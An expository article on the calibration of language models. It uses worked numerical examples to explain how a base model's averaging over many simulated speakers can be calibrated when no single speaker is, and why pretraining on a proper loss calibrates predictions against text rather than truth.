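# Calibration of a mixture of simulated speakers and calibration of a single speaker

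## What calibration means for a language model, and what a mixture of speakers is

Language models assign probabilities to text, and these can be well or badly calibrated, just as a weather forecaster's can. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. A model learns from text by a very large number of authors, who disagree and differ in how much they know, so its probabilities can also be described as an average over the people who might have written the passage so far. An average over people can have properties that none of them has individually. This matters in practice because developers usually go on to train the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant, and the resulting model is usually more overconfident than the original.

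### Next-token probabilities and the two stages of training

The unit of text is the token, which is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens $w_1 \dots w_n$, a model returns a probability $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$ for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence, runs the model on the longer sequence and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the same distribution can therefore be used for both prediction and generation. It can suggest the next word on a phone keyboard or write a document from scratch.

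Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over existing text and adjust its parameters to reduce the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues documents. It can already serve as a crude assistant. The usual method, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is to write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and let the model fill in the assistant's next turn.

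The second stage, post-training, adjusts the parameters further so that the model writes those turns the way the developers want. It covers supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference fine-tuning (raising the probability of answers that raters prefer) and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that score well). A persona is a model's representation of one speaker's traits, and the Assistant is the persona that post-training makes more probable.

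### Calibration and how to measure it

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The confidence is easy to get for multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave their models a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", and read off the probabilities of the letters. Free-form answers are harder, because one answer's probability is split among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. One can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in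 *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration using the probability $c$ of a model's most probable answer to each question. The model is calibrated if, for every value of $c$, the answers with that probability are correct a fraction $c$ of the time. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions, so the same model may be calibrated on trivia and miscalibrated on arithmetic.

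Real data never supply enough answers at exactly 0.70, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence (confidence exceeds accuracy), and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

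$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its answers fall into three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest, but the ECE doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the direction of each gap. The ECE also depends on the binning. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.765 and the accuracy is 0.67, so the ECE drops to 0.095 because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the upper two.

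A worse problem is that an uninformative forecaster can have a perfect ECE. If a forecaster announces 67% for every question without reading it, and is right 67% of the time, her ECE is exactly zero. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every morning. This forecaster is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

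What she lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure of it is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Always saying 50% earns 0.25. Here are three sets of confidences for the same 100 answers:

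| Confidence in the low, middle and high bins | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 (the model) | 0.115 | 0.67 | 0.216 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 (the base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.221 |
| 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 (the model, corrected) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.202 |

The miscalibrated model has a slightly better Brier score than the calibrated forecaster who knows nothing about the individual questions, and the corrected model scores better than both. The correction changes the model's probabilities but not their order, so its AUROC stays the same. A model can therefore lose its calibration and still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before.

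### The mixture of speakers

The idea that a language model simulates the people behind its text goes back to two works. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network predicting text can infer properties of the agent who wrote it. In *Simulators*, janus (2022) distinguished the simulator (the trained network) from the characters it can simulate. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described a chat program as maintaining a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation continues.

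Call any author or character whose words the model might be predicting a speaker. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, a)$$

The sum is over speakers $a$. The first factor is the probability that $a$ is writing, given the prompt, and the second is the probability that $a$ would continue with $y$. This weighted average is the mixture. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write it as an integral over the author's hidden states, including emotions, beliefs and goals, and therefore call base models "persona mixture models".

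For example, a prompt might contain an exam question with two options, B and C, but not show whether the page is the official answer key (probability 0.7) or a weak student's answers (0.3). The answer key would give C with probability 0.8, and the student would give it with probability 0.3. The mixture therefore gives C a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the answer on the page turns out to be B, the probability that the page is the answer key falls from 0.7 to 0.4 by Bayes' rule, and the next prediction gives the student more weight.

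Andreas built a toy version of this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the documents he sampled from the network, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the third, close to the true proportions. A linear classifier could recover the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. In this toy setting, the network had learned something very like $P(a \mid x)$. Web text doesn't come from three distinct types of author, and Andreas says that real models infer their authors much less cleanly.

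The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of sorting the possible sources of a text, whether or not the network computes anything about speakers. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether characters have a representation inside the model. The model also doesn't have to settle on one speaker before the text determines which it is. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a chat program claims to be thinking of an object and the user regenerates its final reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

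### Who is speaking, what they will say, and how sure they are

The mixture contains two kinds of uncertainty. The model can be uncertain about who is speaking, which means that $P(a \mid x)$ is spread over many speakers. It can also be uncertain about what a given speaker will say, which means that $P(y \mid x, a)$ is spread over many continuations. The speaker's own confidence, whether the speaker is a person or a character, is separate from both. No probability in the formula represents it, and it affects the prediction only through what that speaker tends to write.

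A model's uncertainty can differ from the uncertainty of the speaker it simulates. Suppose the prompt is clearly an exam's answer key, with nine entries filled in and the tenth missing. The speaker is almost certainly the examiner, who is sure of the answers and lists one letter per question without hedging. A model that cannot work out the tenth question may still give C a probability of only 0.6. That 0.6 is the model's probability that the key lists C. It does not mean that the examiner is 60% sure of C, or that the model predicts the examiner is.

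A model can also be confident in its prediction when the speaker it is simulating is unsure. For example, it may give a probability of 0.99 to the words "I don't know" when continuing the diary of a habitual doubter. A speaker's text doesn't always reveal the speaker's confidence. On a multiple-choice sheet, a guess looks the same as an answer the student is sure of. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that students write down specific answers they have little confidence in when an exam gives no credit for blanks.

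Whether uncertainty is about who is speaking or about what they will write depends on how finely we distinguish speakers. If a speaker's identity includes all of their beliefs, as the hidden states of Kang and colleagues do, then "the examiner whose tenth answer is C" and "the examiner whose tenth answer is B" count as two speakers. Each would write a known letter, and the 0.6 becomes a weight on speakers. Neither the prediction nor the examiner's certainty depends on this choice, but any claim about how many speakers a model averages over, or how confident each one is, has to specify how finely it distinguishes them.

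### Text and truth

So far "correct" has had two meanings. A model is calibrated against text if continuations to which it gives probability $q$ match the document a fraction $q$ of the time. Kalai and Vempala use a definition of this kind, which compares the probability that a model generates a piece of information with that information's frequency in naturally occurring language. A model is calibrated against truth if answers to which it gives probability $q$ are correct a fraction $q$ of the time. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) defines calibration in this second way, saying that a proportion $q$ of the statements a model rates near $q$ should be factual.

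Calibration against text and calibration against truth differ where people are often wrong. If four in five passages on a question repeat a popular myth, a model calibrated against text should give the myth a probability of about 0.8 in those passages. With enough such questions, the model will be very badly calibrated against truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for this weakness with 817 questions. It calls the errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false statements that are likely under the distribution of the training text. In janus's account, they are not a malfunction, because pretraining optimises a model to be realistic, and a realistic prediction of people includes their mistakes.

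The answer key is the special case in which both standards agree, because its answers are correct, apart from misprints. janus notes that researchers use something close to this when they begin a prompt with several correctly answered questions, so that the model has to predict how a list of right answers will continue. In practice, calibration against truth also relies on a key. Kadavath and colleagues describe their standard as accepted truth "according to humans", and a benchmark applies it by checking answers against a reference list that somebody wrote.

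### The question

Post-training changes the mixture. In the extreme case, called collapse, it replaces the whole average with the distribution of one speaker, the Assistant. Sharpening instead raises every probability to the same power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which are more confident but in the same order. Either change could make a calibrated base model overconfident, but sharpening doesn't involve speakers. The question is whether post-trained models are overconfident because a single confident speaker has replaced a calibrated average, or for a reason unrelated to speakers. The answer also matters for the philosophical question of whose credences a model's probabilities are. A credence is an agent's degree of belief. If a mixture gives 70% to a claim that no speaker in it believes to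 degree 70%, it isn't obvious whose credence that 70% would be, or whether it would be anyone's.

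## How an average can be calibrated when no speaker in it is

A mixture can be perfectly calibrated even if every speaker in it is certain of every answer and often wrong. The mixture's uncertainty then comes entirely from disagreement between the speakers. How often they make the same mistakes determines whether they disagree too much, too little or the right amount for the mixture to be calibrated.

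### A worked example

Suppose yes/no questions come in two equally common classes, easy and hard, and every speaker answers every question with a flat yes or no. The leading answer is the one most speakers give. In the easy class, 90% of speakers give the leading answer, and it is right on 90% of the questions. In the hard class, both figures are 60%. The prompt contains the question but no clue about who is answering, so all speakers have equal weight.

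The mixture gives the leading answer a probability of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. Those answers are right 90% and 60% of the time, so both points of the reliability diagram lie on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. Overall accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

How often a single speaker is right depends on when she departs from the majority. This example assumes that, within each class of questions, whether she follows the majority is independent of whether the majority is right. On 100 easy questions, the majority answer is right 90 times, and she gives it on 81 of those. It is wrong 10 times, and she rejects it on one of those, so she gets 82 right. On 100 hard questions, she gets 52 right, 36 by following the majority and 16 by dissenting. In total she is right on 134 of 200 questions, or 67%, though she is certain of every answer.

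| | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, all | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| One speaker | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.330 |

The mixture is more accurate than a single speaker because its most probable answer is always the one most common among its speakers, while a single speaker sometimes departs from that answer at random. The mixture's confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas a single speaker's confidence does not, because she is equally sure of everything. The mixture's confidence varies with difficulty because it depends on how many speakers disagree. A single careful person who said 90% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones would produce the same probabilities, but the mixture contains no such person.

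The mixture's calibration depends on the assumption that the share of speakers who give the leading answer equals the frequency with which that answer is right. The two can differ. If 90% of speakers agreed on answers that were right only 70% of the time, the mixture would be overconfident by 0.2 on those questions. Training on text pushes a language model to match the share of people who write an answer, but this alone does not make the model's confidence match how often the answer is right.

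The assumption about when a speaker dissents matters less. Average accuracy across speakers is 67% whatever the pattern of dissent, because the share of speakers who are right on a question is either the leading share or the remainder. The assumption only ensures that the speakers are equally accurate. Without it, one speaker in ten could be an expert who is always right, while the others average 63%. That expert would be certain and calibrated, but the mixture's probabilities would be the same as before, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the mixture included an expert.

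### How speakers share their errors

If many speakers are each certain of every answer but right on only 70% of questions, each is overconfident by 0.3. Their average can be underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, depending on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

If the speakers' errors are independent, about 70% of the speakers are right on each question, so the average gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7. With 101 speakers, its leading answer is right on more than 99.99% of questions, so the average is underconfident by about 0.3.

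If all the speakers make the same errors, they never disagree. The average gives their common answer a probability of 1, but the answer is right 70% of the time, so the average is overconfident by 0.3, as is each speaker alone.

The average is calibrated at a point between these extremes. Suppose 82% of the speakers are right on each of about 82% of the questions, and only 18% are right on each of the others. Each speaker is still right about 70% of the time, since 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70. The leading answer now always has a probability of 0.82, and it is right on 82% of questions.

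| Errors | Correlation between two speakers' errors | Confidence of the average | Accuracy of the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.70 | nearly 1 | underconfident by 0.30 |
| Partly shared | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.82 | calibrated |
| Identical | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | overconfident by 0.30 |

The speakers are equally accurate and equally overconfident in all three rows, so these two properties of the individuals don't determine whether their average is calibrated.

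Real forecasters are rarely completely independent. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note that errors seldom cancel in practice because the forecasts usually draw on overlapping information and similar methods. People who write about a subject also read one another. When most of them repeat the same myth, the bottom row of the table applies to the mixture.

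The size of the group matters too. With independent errors, the average passes from overconfidence to underconfidence as speakers join it:

| Number of speakers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.70 | more than 0.9999 |

Three speakers are enough to remove nearly all of the overconfidence, and five already overshoot.

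There is evidence from human experts that averaging repairs overconfidence. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, used data from a large risk study and from training exercises in which experts gave whole probability distributions for unknown quantities. The experts tended to be overconfident, and an equally weighted average of their distributions was better calibrated than the individual distributions. In the training data, calibration improved quickly as the group grew from one expert to five or six and only modestly after that. Results for continuous quantities aren't directly comparable with results for yes/no questions, but a gain that levels off without overshooting into underconfidence is roughly what one would expect from experts who share some of their errors.

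### Calibrated forecasters with fixed weights

Averaging makes overconfident speakers less confident, and it makes calibrated speakers underconfident for the same reason. Statisticians call a weighted average of probability forecasts a linear pool. Hora proved that a linear pool of well-calibrated experts can only be worse calibrated than they are. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) states that, for the probability of an event, any weighted average that gives weight to two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

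The proof for two forecasters is short. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. The forecasters give yes the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, which vary from question to question. Both are calibrated, so $E[Y \mid p_1] = p_1$ and $E[Y \mid p_2] = p_2$, where $E$ is the average over questions. The pool is

$$P = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

with a weight $w$ that lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is the same for every question.

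Take all the questions on which the first forecaster gives a particular $p_1$. A fraction $p_1$ of them turn out yes, so the average of $Y p_1$ over them is $p_1^2$. Averaging over all values of $p_1$ gives $E[Y p_1] = E[p_1^2]$, and likewise $E[Y p_2] = E[p_2^2]$. Therefore

$$E[YP] = w\,E[p_1^2] + (1-w)\,E[p_2^2]$$

If $P$ were calibrated, the same reasoning would give $E[YP] = E[P^2]$. But multiplying out the square shows that

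$$w\,p_1^2 + (1-w)\,p_2^2 - P^2 = w(1-w)(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

and so

$$E[YP] - E[P^2] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasters always agree. If they ever differ, $P$ is therefore not calibrated.

Both forecasters and the pool $P$ match the overall frequency of yes on average. If the difference is positive, yes tends to be more frequent than $P$ where $P$ is high and less frequent where $P$ is low. The pool is then underconfident, because its probabilities are too close to the overall frequency.

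An example from Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, shows the effect in numbers. Two weather experts make forecasts over a period divided into three equal parts. The last column gives their equally weighted average:

| Part of the period | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Actual frequency of rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
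| Last | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Expert 1 is calibrated, because it rains on a third of the days in the first two parts combined and on two thirds of the days in the last. Expert 2 is calibrated for the same reason, with the order of the parts reversed. But their average is not calibrated, because it rains two thirds of the time when the average is 1/2 and never when it is 1/3. $E[YP]$ is 12/54 and $E[P^2]$ is 11/54. The difference of 1/54 matches the formula for equal weights and forecasts that differ by 1/3 in two of the three parts.

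Averaging loses information here because the experts know different things and an average cannot combine their knowledge. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, illustrates this with two doctors. One has seen only a patient's MRI scan and the other only the blood test, and each gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than 0.9, but any average of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9.

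Suppose that half of all patients are healthy, that each doctor always gives either 0.9 or 0.1, and that the two tests err independently. When both doctors give 0.9, their average is 0.9, but the odds that the patient is healthy are 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average of 0.5 is correct. The average is therefore underconfident only when the doctors agree, because it doesn't account for the further evidence that agreement between people with different information provides.

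Satopää traces the two-forecaster result to a 1995 paper by Dawid and others. Later work, including Hora's and Ranjan and Gneiting's, extended it to any number of forecasters, and Satopää's own paper extends it from yes/no events to any numerical outcome. As a practical example, he describes the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The plain average of these forecasts was underconfident, and moving it away from 0.5 significantly reduced its squared error. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) also reports that a linear pool tends towards underconfidence as the crowd becomes more diverse. Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate the pool by passing it through a fitted curve.

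For mixtures with fixed weights, the theorem also implies that if the average is calibrated and the speakers sometimes disagree, at least one speaker must be miscalibrated. The speakers in the two-class example are overconfident, and if they had all been calibrated but still disagreed, their average would have been miscalibrated.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Machine learning offers a direct test, because engineers often train an ensemble of networks on the same task and average their output probabilities. Wu and Gales (2021) asked in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* whether calibrating the members is enough to calibrate the ensemble.

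Each network in an ensemble gives its own top answer at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top answer, so the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated overall, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. If the ensemble were also calibrated overall, its accuracy would equal its confidence, so it could be no more accurate than its members are on average. But people usually build an ensemble because it is more accurate than its members, and such an ensemble must be underconfident if its members are calibrated.

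This limit does not apply to the two-class mixture because its speakers are not calibrated. Their confidence of 1 allows the average to be both calibrated and more accurate than they are (0.75 against 0.67).

Wu and Gales tested the argument on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, using 10,000 test images. They adjusted confidence by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. When they gave the members their best temperature and then averaged their predictions, the ensemble's reliability curve lay above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence. The ensemble's best temperature was also consistently lower than the members'.

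They also compared rescaling the members before averaging with rescaling the average afterwards, for ensembles of four types of network:

| Type of network | Accuracy of the ensemble | ECE, no rescaling | ECE, members rescaled first | ECE, average rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
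| Wide ResNet-28 | 83.5% | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Rescaling the average did slightly better in every row, but the advantage is clear only for LeNet, an old and much less accurate design. For DenseNet-121, neither method changed the ECE noticeably.

An experiment by Wu and Gales comes closer to the theorem. They built an ensemble of ten networks for each of the four types, calibrated each ensemble, and averaged the four results with fitted weights that were the same for every image. The components had ECEs of 0.016 to 0.022. Their average had an ECE of 0.022 and a reliability curve typically slightly above the diagonal, and recalibrating it lowered the ECE to 0.012. The average was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the best component. In the theorem, underconfidence is proportional to the squared differences between forecasts, so the effect should be small for networks that learned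 from the same images and rarely differ. Speakers in web text differ far more than these networks do.

### Weights that change with the prompt

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the weights in its mixture are the probabilities $P(a \mid x)$, which change with every prompt. The proof takes $w$ outside an average over questions, which is allowed only if $w$ is the same for all of them. When $w$ varies, calibration of the first forecaster still gives $E[Yp_1] = E[p_1^2]$, but it no longer guarantees that $E[wYp_1] = E[wp_1^2]$.

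Satopää gives an example in which varying weights produce a calibrated average. Someone rolls a fair die, and two calibrated forecasters estimate the probability that the number is even. Forecaster 1 learns only whether the roll is a 1, and forecaster 2 learns only whether it is a 6. If the roll is not a 1, three of the five remaining numbers are even, so forecaster 1 gives 0.6. If it is not a 6, two of the five remaining numbers are even, so forecaster 2 gives 0.4.

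| Roll | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average with equal weights | Average with varying weights | Actual frequency of even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the average is underconfident at both ends, as the theorem requires. The varying weights put all the weight on forecaster 1 when the roll is a 1 and on forecaster 2 when it is a 6, and are equal otherwise. This average is calibrated, and it uses everything the two forecasters know.

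Besides varying, the weights have to carry information about the answer that the individual forecasts lack. In the die example they do, because a weight of 1 on forecaster 2 means that the roll is a 6. If the weights varied with something unrelated to the answer, such as the day of the week, each forecaster would still be calibrated among the questions with any given weight. The proof would then work with only a small change, and the average would be underconfident by $E[w(1-w)(p_1-p_2)^2]$.

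A language model's mixture weights are probabilities about who is writing, which it can infer only from cues in the prompt such as style, subject and earlier answers. Some cues are also evidence about whether the next answer is right. For example, a page with nine correct answers is more likely to be an answer key, so its tenth answer is more likely to be right. Other cues, such as British spelling, may be strong evidence about the author without being evidence about the answer. A language model can therefore have a calibrated mixture of calibrated speakers, but the variation in its weights doesn't guarantee one.

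When the prompt identifies the speaker completely, that speaker's weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is that speaker's distribution. The average is then calibrated only if the speakers are calibrated on the prompts that identify them.

### Uncertainty within speakers and between them

The examples so far differ in where the uncertainty of the average comes from. For a yes/no question, a convenient measure of uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. It is also the average Brier score of a calibrated forecast of $p$.

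Let $p_a$ be the probability that speaker $a$ writes yes and $w_a$ the speaker's weight, so that the mixture gives yes the probability $p = \sum_a w_a p_a$. Its uncertainty has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_a w_a\,p_a(1-p_a) \;+\; \sum_a w_a\,(p_a - p)^2$$

The first part is the spread within speakers, which is the average uncertainty about what a given speaker will write. The second is the spread between speakers, which measures how far they differ from the average. The equation holds because the first sum equals $p - \sum_a w_a p_a^2$ and the second equals $\sum_a w_a p_a^2 - p^2$. In the two-class example, all the spread is between speakers, since each speaker always gives a definite answer.

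Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves a general version of this split for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. He calls the spread between forecasters disagreement, $D$, and shows that it measures how much averaging improves their performance. The Brier score of their average forecast equals their average Brier score minus $D$.

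Disagreement therefore affects calibration twice. It raises the uncertainty of the average by $D$, and it lowers the actual error by $D$. Suppose we measure overconfidence as the actual Brier score minus the one that the forecast would earn if it were calibrated. Then

$$\text{overconfidence of the average} = \text{average overconfidence of the speakers} - 2D$$

Krüger states the case in which the forecasters' own overconfidence is zero and the weights are fixed. The pool is then underconfident by twice the expected disagreement. The same subtraction covers all the earlier examples with fixed weights:

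| Example | Overconfidence of the speakers | Disagreement $D$ | Overconfidence of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of question | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Partly shared errors | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Identical errors | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two weather experts | 0 | 0.019 | −0.037 |

These figures are in units of the Brier score, so they differ from the gaps between confidence and accuracy given earlier. The last column is zero when disagreement is exactly half of the speakers' overconfidence. A zero doesn't guarantee full calibration, because overconfidence on some questions could cancel underconfidence on others. In the two examples with a zero, though, the average is calibrated at every probability.

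None of this can be read off the average itself. Here are three mixtures that all give yes a probability of 0.7:

| Speakers | Spread within | Spread between | Probability that one speaker writes yes twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always write yes, 30% always write no | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Everyone writes yes with probability 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Half write yes with probability 0.9, half with 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

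Sampling more answers to the same prompt doesn't distinguish the three mixtures, because all three produce yes 70% of the time. Pairs of answers from the same speaker would, as the last column shows. Suppose a speaker answers two similar questions independently, with the same probability of writing yes to each. The probability of two yeses is then $\sum_a w_a p_a^2$, which is $p^2$ plus the spread between speakers. Subtracting $p^2 = 0.49$ from the last column therefore gives this spread.

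Independence is a strong assumption here, because people who have just written yes tend to stick with that answer. Asking the same question twice would therefore make the speakers look more different from one another than they are.

The split also depends on how finely we distinguish speakers, as with the examiner's answer key. If we count speakers who are about to give different answers as different speakers, the second mixture in the table becomes the first.

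## Why training on text calibrates the average, and against what

Averaging over speakers produces calibrated probabilities only if the speakers disagree by the right amount or the weights carry the right information. Pretraining can produce calibrated probabilities because matching the frequencies in the training text lowers the model's loss. But those frequencies measure what people write, which may not be true.

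### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Take all the questions on which a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7, and suppose that the text continues with that answer only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as a single alternative, the average loss on these questions is

$$-0.6 \log 0.7 - 0.4 \log 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

A probability of 0.6 would instead give a loss of 0.673, the lowest possible. Statisticians call a loss function proper if, as here, the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency. The squared error used in the Brier score is also proper.

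*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version of this for yes/no predictions. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by any function that replaces each probability with another, such as 0.7 with 0.6, regardless of the question. If the predictor is calibrated, each probability already equals the frequency of "yes" among the questions that receive it, so replacing it cannot help. If it isn't, replacing each probability with that frequency lowers the loss.

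But minimising a proper loss doesn't always lead to calibration. In a counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, half of the data points have the label 0 and lie evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have the label 1 and lie evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore a staircase: 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest loss is severely miscalibrated, and logistic regression can't turn it into the staircase that would fix it.

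Large neural networks can express many more corrections, since a few extra layers can compute a simple one. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained network to have made the easy ones already. For the network to be calibrated on new data, its loss there must also be close to its training loss. Engineers trained an earlier generation of image classifiers to fit small datasets exactly, and these were poorly calibrated on new images. Many language models are trained on each passage only about once, so their losses on training data and new data are nearly the same.

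### The theorem for classes of answer

Nakkiran and colleagues state their theorem for classes of answer, such as all the strings that name Canberra as the capital of Australia. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings.

Their adjustments change the probability of the leading class. An adjustment assigns a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence $c$. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the leading class by $e^\tau$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. According to the theorem, a model's confidence in its leading class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment reduces its loss.

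To see why, take the questions on which the leading class has probability $c$, and let $f$ be the frequency with which the answer in the text belongs to that class. The adjustment changes the average loss on these questions by

$$\Delta(\tau) = -\tau f + \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau})$$

The first term comes from multiplying the probabilities and the second from rescaling them. The slope of this function is

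$$\Delta'(\tau) = \frac{c\,e^{\tau}}{1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}} - f$$

The fraction is the adjusted confidence. With no adjustment, $\tau = 0$ and the slope is $c - f$, which is the calibration gap. A small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss unless the gap is zero. In that case the loss is already at its minimum, because the slope increases with $\tau$. In the example with $c = 0.7$ and $f = 0.6$, the best adjustment multiplies the leading class's weight by 9/14, or about 0.64. This lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023.

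Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments can reduce its loss only slightly. Both results cover only the class the model rates most probable. Calibrating the probabilities of all the classes together would require a much larger family of adjustments, and they don't expect a model to learn them all. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the second and third most probable answers have the right probabilities.

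### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem applies to any model, trained or not, so it doesn't establish whether real models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to answer that question, and they describe both as conjectures.

One explanation is that, after pretraining, no adjustment the model could easily have learned would reduce its loss further. The support cited for this is an earlier proof that minimising the loss over a family of networks rules out improvements that somewhat smaller networks could compute. Real training only approximates that minimum.

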